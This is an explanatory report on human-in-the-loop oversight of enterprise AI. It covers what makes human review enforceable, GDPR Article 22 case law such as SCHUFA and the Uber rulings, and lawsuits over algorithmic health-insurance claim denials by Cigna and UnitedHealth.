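# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight as a Governance Standard for Enterprise AI, and What Would Make It Enforceable

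## What human-in-the-loop oversight is, and what would make it a standard

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) oversight means that an AI system's output or action takes effect only after a person has approved it. Companies use it when they want the system to do most of the work on a decision but want a person to make the final choice.

Suppose a bank buys an AI system that reads loan applications, scores the applicants and recommends refusing some. With a person in the loop, each recommendation goes to a loan officer, and no refusal letter leaves the bank until she signs it. With a person on the loop, the system refuses applicants by itself while the officer watches a screen and can stop a letter before it goes out. With review afterwards only, all the letters go out and an auditor reads a sample at the end of the month.

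The arrangements differ in what happens when the officer is ill for a week. If she is in the loop, the refusals pile up on her desk. If she is on the loop, the letters go out with nobody watching. If she reviews decisions afterwards, her absence changes nothing, because she has no part in the daily work.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on this kind of counterfactual. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A mandatory signature is a gate, however routine it has become. A veto window, in which the refusal goes out after an hour unless somebody stops it, is a switch,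 even if the officer's screen looks much the same. Baum and Laux class review afterwards as a delayed form of on-the-loop control, because it corrects how the system will treat later applicants. It does not help an applicant who has already been refused unless the bank reopens the file.

Whether the label applies also depends on the step. The same bank might require a person to sign every refusal but let the system alone decide whose application an officer sees first. A claim that a product "has a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the seller names the step.

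Human oversight is the wider term, and covers review before, during or after the system acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. This working definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Oversight requires people to monitor the system and intervene when needed, and it is effective when it makes harms less likely and less severe. The paper divides the work into at least three layers. At the bank, an officer who corrects a single refusal works in the real-time layer. An analyst who notices that refusals in one district have doubled, and has the model retrained, works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer who makes sure the loan desk follows the law and the bank's contracts works in the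 compliance layer.

Baum and Laux use "human oversight" more narrowly, to mean oversight by someone who stands outside the decision chain and has the preparation and power to intervene. An officer who must click on every refusal is part of that chain, and if she clicks without judging the case, she is not overseeing it. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a signature proves only that a person was present, not that she contributed anything useful.

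### How reviewers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The officer sees a payslip that contradicts the system's income figure and signs anyway, because the system is usually right. This can happen even on the first file of the day, with plenty of time. Baum and Laux see a risk of automation bias when the same person runs and oversees a process. They also describe a slower effect, in which someone who works with a system long enough begins to see cases through its categories and loses some of the independence that made their second opinion useful.

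Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's care as requests for approval multiply. If the officer has 200 refusals to sign in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets worsen the problem when they reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Sending the officer fewer files would relieve the fatigue but do little about automation bias, which needs other remedies, such as having her form a view before she sees the score.

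### The case for making it a norm

Errors are the most obvious reason to want a person in the loop. EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or making payments. Of these leaders, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or repair, though EY did not measure how serious the problems were. A person who checks the output first might stop such a mistake before it harms anyone. Suppose the bank's system wrongly recommends refusing 50 applicants in a month. An officer with a detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches) of 60% would prevent 30 of those refusals, while an officer who signs everything would prevent none. An officer also does harm whenever she overturns a correct recommendation.

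Human review also makes someone accountable, because a supervisor or a court can question the officer who signed off on a decision, which it cannot do with software. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that in a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large firms, 37% said AI had confused who owns a decision. A named reviewer gives the decision an owner, as Dan Leiva, an adviser to companies on AI, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. Leiva adds that the reviewer must be able to halt the process without a penalty, since otherwise nobody will.

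Companies also face pressure from laws and customers to keep a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and in a survey of the public EY (2026) published in March, 66% said human oversight remains essential. The practice also fits how companies already work. For example, a bank that has always required a signature on refusals can keep that requirement when AI starts drafting the recommendations.

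This is a good argument, but it assumes a reviewer who can spot the error and has the authority to act. When the reviewer lacks either, Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so. The reviewer then takes the blame for a decision that the system in effect made. Adding reviewers may not help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between them.

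### What surveys show about adoption

Fully autonomous AI was rare in British finance in 2024. In a survey reported in Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, 118 firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. European insurers still seem to be at a similar stage. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using generative AI, most of them only as a proof of concept. In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, the law firm RPC describes human in the loop as "a core principle" for these insurers.

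*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of large organisations are scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In EY's survey of leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Some 62% said capable human judgment covers most or all of their agents, but only 23% said they apply it consistently to every one.

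More than half of the decision-makers in the Help Net Security report said that their AI can act within set rules without regular checks, or can complete a process without anyone's approval. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another survey, in which 77% of companies hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without a person approving it. These findings are compatible because the survey questions differed. A manager can be reluctant in principle to let AI act alone and still have a chatbot that has been answering customers by itself for a year.

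"Human review" is an equally loose term. In a survey of 919 leaders by the software vendor Dynatrace, people verified 69% of the decisions that AI agents made, according to a Japanese trade report, @IT's *まだ信用されていない「AIエージェントによる意思決定」 “人の目”による主な検証方法とは* (2026). The most common methods were data quality checks (50%), review of the agents' outputs (47%) and monitoring for drift and anomalies (41%). Checking data quality and monitoring for drift are forms of oversight, but neither requires a person to review an agent's action before the agent takes it.

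The most quoted figure is Deloitte's (2026) finding that 21% of senior leaders reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, all at firms that already used AI. Of these, 23% were using agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to within two years. Deloitte is a consultancy, and companies that worry about AI governance are its potential clients. The figure is also self-reported, and it measures governance, not the quality of review. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear boundaries on which decisions need human approval, real-time monitoring, and audit trails of what agents did. A bank could have all of these and its officers could still miss most of the wrong refusals. The other surveys don't measure the quality of review either, and EY says that its study does not assess whether controls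 are effective.

Some firms seem to treat human approval as a temporary stage, so HITL may not become the permanent norm. In EY's survey, only 6% of respondents, roughly a hundred organisations, reported that they could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. These organisations were more willing than the rest to let agents carry out financial transactions without prior human approval (54% against 33%). The group is small and the finding is only a correlation, but it fits what Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services firm Cognizant, told TechTarget. He said that people there must sign off on the transactions that agents initiate, but that the company is moving towards on-the-loop supervision as its trust in the agents grows.

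### Four senses of "standard"

Whether HITL "will become a standard" depends on the sense of the word.

A standard can mean common practice. If most banks have an officer sign refusals that an AI recommends, a bank that skips this step may look careless, but it has broken no rule. Surveys can measure only this kind of standard, and they measure it poorly.

"Standard" can mean a technical document in which a standards body publishes requirements or guidance. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Such a document is useful mainly because it can spell out exactly what a reviewer must see and what the bank must record.

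A standard can also be a contract term. The bank might require its software vendor to build in an approval step, or an insurer might make one a condition of cover. The parties can enforce such a term against each other, but an applicant who was refused a loan is usually not a party to either contract. RPC counts DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, among the useful guardrails for such requirements in supply chains.

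Finally, it can mean a legal duty, which a regulator or court can enforce against everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. These senses influence one another. A law may refer to a technical standard, a contract may copy it, and a court deciding what a reasonable bank would have done may look at common practice. Still, a firm can meet the standard in one sense and fail it in another, and a forecast about one sense is a poor guide to the others.

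### Five things an enforceable rule needs

A rule on human review needs five elements before anyone can enforce it, whether it sits in a statute or in a contract.

| Element | What it settles | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which decisions or actions need review | Every refusal, or only those above a certain sum? |
| Duty-holder | Who must make sure that review happens | The bank, the software vendor or the officer? |
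| Test of quality | What counts as real review | A signature, a reading of the file, or a minimum detection rate? |
| Evidence | What the duty-holder must be able to show | Logs, reasons for each decision, results of tests on reviewers |
| Sanction | What follows from a breach | A fine, an order to stop, damages, or a fresh decision for the applicant |

A rule might require a person to review every loan refusal that an AI system recommends. This makes clear when a review is needed but not who is responsible for it, so the bank can blame the vendor's approval screen and the vendor can blame the bank's staffing. The rule also doesn't define review, so an officer with 200 files a day can comply by clicking 200 times, and the log of her clicks is the only evidence that she reviewed them. Finally, the rule states no consequence for a breach.

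The test of quality is the hardest element to write. A regulator cannot judge the quality of review from the override rate alone, which is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. If officers overturn 1% of refusals, the system may be excellent or the officers may be missing its errors. The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, would be more informative, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

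A rule could instead test the conditions of review. EY proposes five conditions. Reviewers need enough attention for the task, the right information, the ability to judge it, and the authority to act along with responsibility for the result. The organisation also needs a procedure for exceptions that it has already tested. An inspector can check most of these by looking at workloads, screens, training and job descriptions. But good conditions do not guarantee good results, and Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and milder. Baum and Laux concede that thresholds for effectiveness are difficult to set where no ground truth exists for what is "safe enough". A lawmaker therefore has to choose between conditions that an inspector can verify and an outcome that matters more but is much harder to measure.

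## GDPR Article 22: Europe's rule against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted solely automated decisions since 2018, whether or not they involve AI. It sets no conditions for good human review and no minimum detection rate. It leaves courts and regulators to work out how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

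### How the article works

Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the rule applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similar degree. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal traits such as finances or performance at work. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by the rule. Choosing which advertisement somebody sees generally falls outside the rule because it affects them too little, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), from the advertising trade publication PPC Land.

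A company may still let a computer decide alone in three cases: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same protections. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

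The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although the drafters worded it as a right. A company can therefore breach it even if nobody complains.

A person can therefore review a decision before or after it is issued. At the bank from the previous section, an officer who judges each refusal before it goes out takes the decision outside Article 22. An officer who reopens a file because an applicant has complained is a safeguard within the article. A bank with a valid exception can let its system refuse applicants by itself, as long as it offers them human review afterwards. This makes it slightly too strong to read the article as a demand for a human in the loop, as Baum and Laux note many people do.

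### The incentive to add a person

If the bank adds an officer to the decision, the prohibition no longer applies, so the bank doesn't need one of the three exceptions. Article 22 no longer requires it to offer human intervention or a way to contest the refusal. The bank is also free of the specific duties to tell applicants that a computer decided and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the general duties of fairness and accuracy, but these are much vaguer.

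This is a fair exchange if the officer reads the files properly, but if she clicks through 200 of them a day, the applicants get neither a real review nor the rights they would have had if the decision were solely automated. The barristers' chambers Cloisters calls the word "solely" a long-standing concern in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Article 14 of the AI Act does not create quite the same incentive, because it requires oversight of high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision.

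European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their guidelines on Article 22. In the passage that Zwenne (2022) quotes, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews what is in effect the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account in making the final decision. Zwenne adds that the intervention must be more than symbolic. The mention of other factors suggests that an officer who sees only the score and a button has nothing to add, but the passage does not settle who has to prove what the officer did.

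### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

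The Court had little evidence about the human role. It did not examine how loan officers handled their files, and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

On the first condition, the Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The second was undisputed, since SCHUFA's calculation was plainly profiling. The third followed from the Wiesbaden court's finding, because a score that nearly always leads to refusal significantly affects the applicant. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, splitting the work between two companies would let both avoid the rule. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

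The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it, and is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies. A German law on scoring might provide one, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because the law covers the use of scores, not their creation. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations.

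A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal scholars, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding. A lender that often approved people with poor scores could argue that its case is different. The Court set no threshold, so the outcome is unclear if a poor score led to refusal in, say, 70% of cases.

On the SCHUFA reasoning, a very low override rate suggests that the score determines the outcome, however carefully the officers read the files. This could give a lender that wants to keep its scores outside Article 22 a reason to overturn some recommendations whether or not they are wrong.

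The judgment is also less helpful when a bank builds its own scoring model, because no outside agency is involved and the question is again whether the bank's officer did enough.

### Uber and Ola: what counts as proof of review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question eight months earlier, on 4 April 2023, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Only one of the cases depended on whether people had really reviewed a deactivation.

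In that case, Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, and they lost the income they earned through the app. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber described the closures as final, with no possibility of reactivation.

Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a specialised team then investigated each signal, using internal protocols and its own experience. According to Uber, the team could close an account only if two employees agreed. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021. It found "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the drivers' claim, as the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains.

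The appeal court looked for evidence that the team had done what Uber described. *April 2023* (2023), a summary by WageIndicator, which tracks pay and labour law, reports that the team worked in Kraków and that nobody had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The trade news site TaxiPoint notes that Uber had also failed to make the reviewers' qualifications clear.

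The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, this overturned the first ruling on the point and meant the decisions counted as solely automated. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. It also refused to let Uber withhold the relevant information as a trade secret, according to the EU agency Eurofound's database entry *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

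The District Court accepted a description of the Kraków team's review process, while the appeal court wanted evidence of how the team had handled actual cases. The employees may have studied every file, but Uber lost because it could not show that they had. A company with careful reviewers and poor records could lose in the same way.

According to WageIndicator, the other Uber case concerned access to data, including data on how the company matches drivers to rides and sets prices. The Ola case, which people often group with the deactivation cases, was also about access to data. Three drivers wanted to see Ola's fraud probability score, their "earning profile" and information on how Ola allocated rides. WageIndicator says the dispute was partly about whether these affected drivers enough to count as automated decisions. Ola had already lost on one point in 2021, when the District Court ordered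 it to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised such a right. Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that the drivers won most of what they asked for on appeal across the three cases.

### The tests that regulators use now

Regulators have since tried to define in advance what counts as human involvement, which the Amsterdam court had to work out from a single case file. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, holds that the involvement must be meaningful and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Clicking to approve a decision therefore isn't enough, and neither is a careful reading by a junior employee who isn't allowed to disagree.

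In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land, the draft requires that assessors have real authority to overrule the algorithm and that they use it when warranted. The second requirement is stricter because a bank could no longer rely on a power of override that exists only in the job description. It is also harder to check, because an inspector who finds no overrides still has to show that some were warranted, which means finding cases that the system got wrong.

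The most detailed test comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its checklist is addressed to those institutions and does not bind companies, though DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends it to them. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises companies on this kind of compliance, so it has some interest in the subject. By its account, the checklist asks whether an organisation has:

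- documented roles, trained operators and procedures for escalating difficult cases
- operators with the authority to override, suspend or disregard the system's output
- decision logs and a way for people to appeal
- an analysis of the root cause after a failure
- performance indicators for the oversight itself

The last item goes beyond the conditions of review. DLA Piper's possible indicators include error-detection rates, override frequency, reaction times and the results of sample reviews. Neither the GDPR nor the Amsterdam ruling requires an organisation to track its error-detection rate. But DLA Piper mentions no minimum score for any indicator, so a bank that recorded a detection rate of 20% could still answer the question.

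DLA Piper also describes it as a sign of symbolic review when a reviewer needs more justification to disagree with the system than to agree with it. If the system recommends refusing an applicant, and the loan officer can refuse with one click but has to write a paragraph to approve, a busy office will end up refusing more applicants. An inspector can see the extra step on the screen without knowing which refusals were wrong.

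The United Kingdom wrote the idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with provisions that came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can add detail through regulations. California's rules go further by defining human involvement.

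The British Act also makes it less important whether a decision counts as solely automated. It keeps a general restriction only for significant decisions that use sensitive data. A company may fully automate other significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A British bank therefore has less reason than a German one to add a token reviewer, but its customers may get a human review only if they ask for it.

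### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed restructuring Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

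That clarification matters most for the contract exception. Under the present text, an applicant can argue that automation was not "necessary" for the contract because an officer could have read the file. The proposal would make that argument much weaker. In August 2026, PPC Land still described the change as a proposal, and the original Article 22 was still the law.

### How the rule is enforced

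The largest penalty under Article 22 so far came that same month, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. The French authority, CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly, and the published summary does not give separate amounts for the two breaches.

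Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

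If the authority is right about the facts, this was an easy case, because there was no reviewer whose work it had to assess. Companies can learn from the fine that leaving people out altogether can be very expensive, but they learn much less about the risk of employing a reviewer who approves everything, which is the cheaper way to avoid the rule. The Amsterdam ruling dealt with symbolic review, but it led to an order to hand over data, not a fine.

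Uber did not fully comply with that order. In October 2023 the District Court found that the company owed €584,000 for failing to explain the deactivation of two drivers, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the total represents 146 days of delay. Uber's 2025 turnover was about €44.5 billion, or roughly €4,000 every three seconds.

Sanctions under Article 22 still appear to be uncommon. PPC Land calls the article an active area of enforcement, but the Uber fine is the only fine among its recent European examples, and the rest are rulings and orders. Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. The Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of all its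 cases, including those unrelated to Article 22, between 2018 and 2023. Large fines can also be overturned after they are announced. An analysis from May 2026 found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

The people affected started the main cases, usually with support from an organisation. OQ complained about her own score. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported the Uber drivers in Amsterdam together with a drivers' union. The 2026 fine resulted from a complaint that a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. A Swiss digital rights group, PersonalData.io, had helped drivers seek data about the decisions that affected them. Uber had already stopped the practice by the time it was fined, six years after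 the complaint.

Few people could bring such a case alone. A survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. Those who do know can rarely tell whether they have a case, because a refusal that an officer considered for an hour looks the same as one that nobody read. The specific right to information about the logic of a decision applies only if the decision was automated, so an applicant may need the bank's records to show that no person was really involved, but may have to show this before she can see them. She can ask for her own personal data in any case, but this need not reveal who opened her file or for how long.

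A regulator can demand those records, and a court can hold their absence against the company, as the Amsterdam appeal court did. The GDPR supports this approach because it requires companies to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles. But somebody still has to bring the case, and a company that logs its reviews in detail may be producing evidence that they were superficial.

A newer claim would extend the rule much further. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, Worker Info Exchange's international foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its system sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. Although two employees can discuss whether to close an account, nobody can approve the price of every ride before it starts, so putting a person in the loop would not be a practical way to comply. If the foundation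 wins, Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how the system works.

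## Health insurers and doctors' sign-off on algorithmic claim denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, a doctor signed off on such denials, so the company formally had a person in the loop. The central question in the lawsuits against Cigna is whether the doctors actually reviewed the claims.

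In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica described Cigna's PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum. The system compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If the procedure matches the diagnosis, the system can approve the claim automatically. If it doesn't, the system flags the claim for denial and passes it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

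Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that his doctor had ordered because of bone pain. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records and still made the wrong decision, so checking a patient's records does not guarantee a good review.

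The savings depended on making review cheap. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which goes through a nurse and then a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the list cost about the same, so Cigna used to pay for them without review. Signing denials in batches made it worthwhile to refuse them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it would previously have paid, and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. If the law had forced Cigna to review each of these claims properly, it might well have gone back to paying most of them.

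### How the time per case became known

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PXDX over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica reviewed. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. ProPublica later attributed the figures to internal spreadsheets, in an article on a congressional inquiry into PXDX.

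Cigna kept these records to manage its staff. Every month it sent its medical directors a scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases. One director, Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's letter, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims in two months. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the spreadsheet's numbers were total denials.

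A patient could not have learned any of this from a denial letter. Van Terheyden became suspicious because his letter was vaguely worded, but it carried a doctor's name and signature, and an inspector checking a sample of such letters would have found a signature on each. The timing records showed how long doctors spent on the claims, which the signatures could not, and the public saw those records only because reporters did.

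ProPublica does not explain how Cigna timed the cases, and an average over a batch does not show how long a doctor spent on any one claim. But the number of denials also suggests that the reviews were brief. Even if Dopke had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing but PXDX, she would have averaged less than ten seconds per claim. An inspector could make this calculation from a count of signatures and a work schedule.

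Review time is more useful for detecting sham reviews than for confirming real ones. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor who leaves a file open for ten minutes may not be reading it. A company that knows regulators will check review times can also slow down its approval screen, which is a problem for any audit measure based on them.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they never stop a patient from receiving care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers in the spreadsheet.

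In its answer to the California lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm". It admits using the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides summarise their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says it would not support the patients' claims anyway. Cigna says the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. It says they could work quickly because the coverage policies already reflected the medical evidence.

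This is a reasonable defence of fast review, since a doctor can quickly check whether a code is on a list. But a doctor who checks only that adds almost nothing to what the software has already done, and 1.2 seconds would be too short even to read the items Cigna mentions. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, also contradicted the company's account. He told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX claims, and that requiring them to would be an "administrative hassle".

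### The California case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. They made three legal claims, none of which relied on a law about AI. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), by Judge Dale Drozd, allowed two of the three to continue. At this stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim.

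He dismissed the most direct claim, for the unpaid benefits themselves, because the patients had not identified the terms in their insurance plans that entitled them to coverage. Showing that nobody properly reviewed an insurance claim therefore does not establish that the insurer should have paid it.

The second claim was for breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. The patients said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. Drozd rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that it conflicted with the plan's plain language, even under the standard most deferential to Cigna.

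The third claim combined two California laws. The state's health code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. The patients argued that Cigna had broken this rule and therefore the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices. Drozd agreed that they had described a violation. He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. The timing figure, which Cigna disputes, helped the case continue.

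Cigna's records also determined who could sue over PXDX. In a statement the company submitted, one of its medical officers said that every PXDX denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letter was on file for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PXDX but had no evidence, so the court dismissed their claims about the system. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, said he learned about PXDX from the ProPublica article, but he also said a denial letter had mentioned it in 2016, which meant his claim under California law was too late.

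In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides in the case report that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they are sharing witnesses with a similar class action in Connecticut. They asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to request class certification, which would allow them to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

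### The Minnesota case against UnitedHealth

The UnitedHealth case, which began in November 2023, concerns larger bills and sicker patients. It involves Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay, such as time in a skilled nursing facility, and that some patients got worse or died as a result. UnitedHealth says that medical directors, not AI, make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

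The plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused them from first exhausting Medicare's appeals process because doing so would have been futile, but held that the federal Medicare Act overrides most of their claims. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, the claims removed included insurance bad faith, unfair insurance practices and unfair competition. Only the claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty to carry out a contract in good faith survived.

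The contract claim depends on a few words in the coverage documents, where UnitedHealth said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court later confirmed that the plaintiffs can sue only over breaches of those documents. This is a narrow basis for enforcing human review, since an insurer could avoid such a claim by leaving that promise out of future documents.

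UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board, and performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the medical directors and care coordinators who make recommendations on this kind of care. It does not have to produce the program's source code or data.

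This choice of evidence suits a dispute about human review, because pay and performance targets may show whether staff felt free to disagree with nH Predict, whereas the source code would show what it recommended. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but a higher denial rate does not show who made the decisions or whether they were wrong. The order gives no figure for the time spent reviewing each claim, like the 1.2-second average reported for Cigna.

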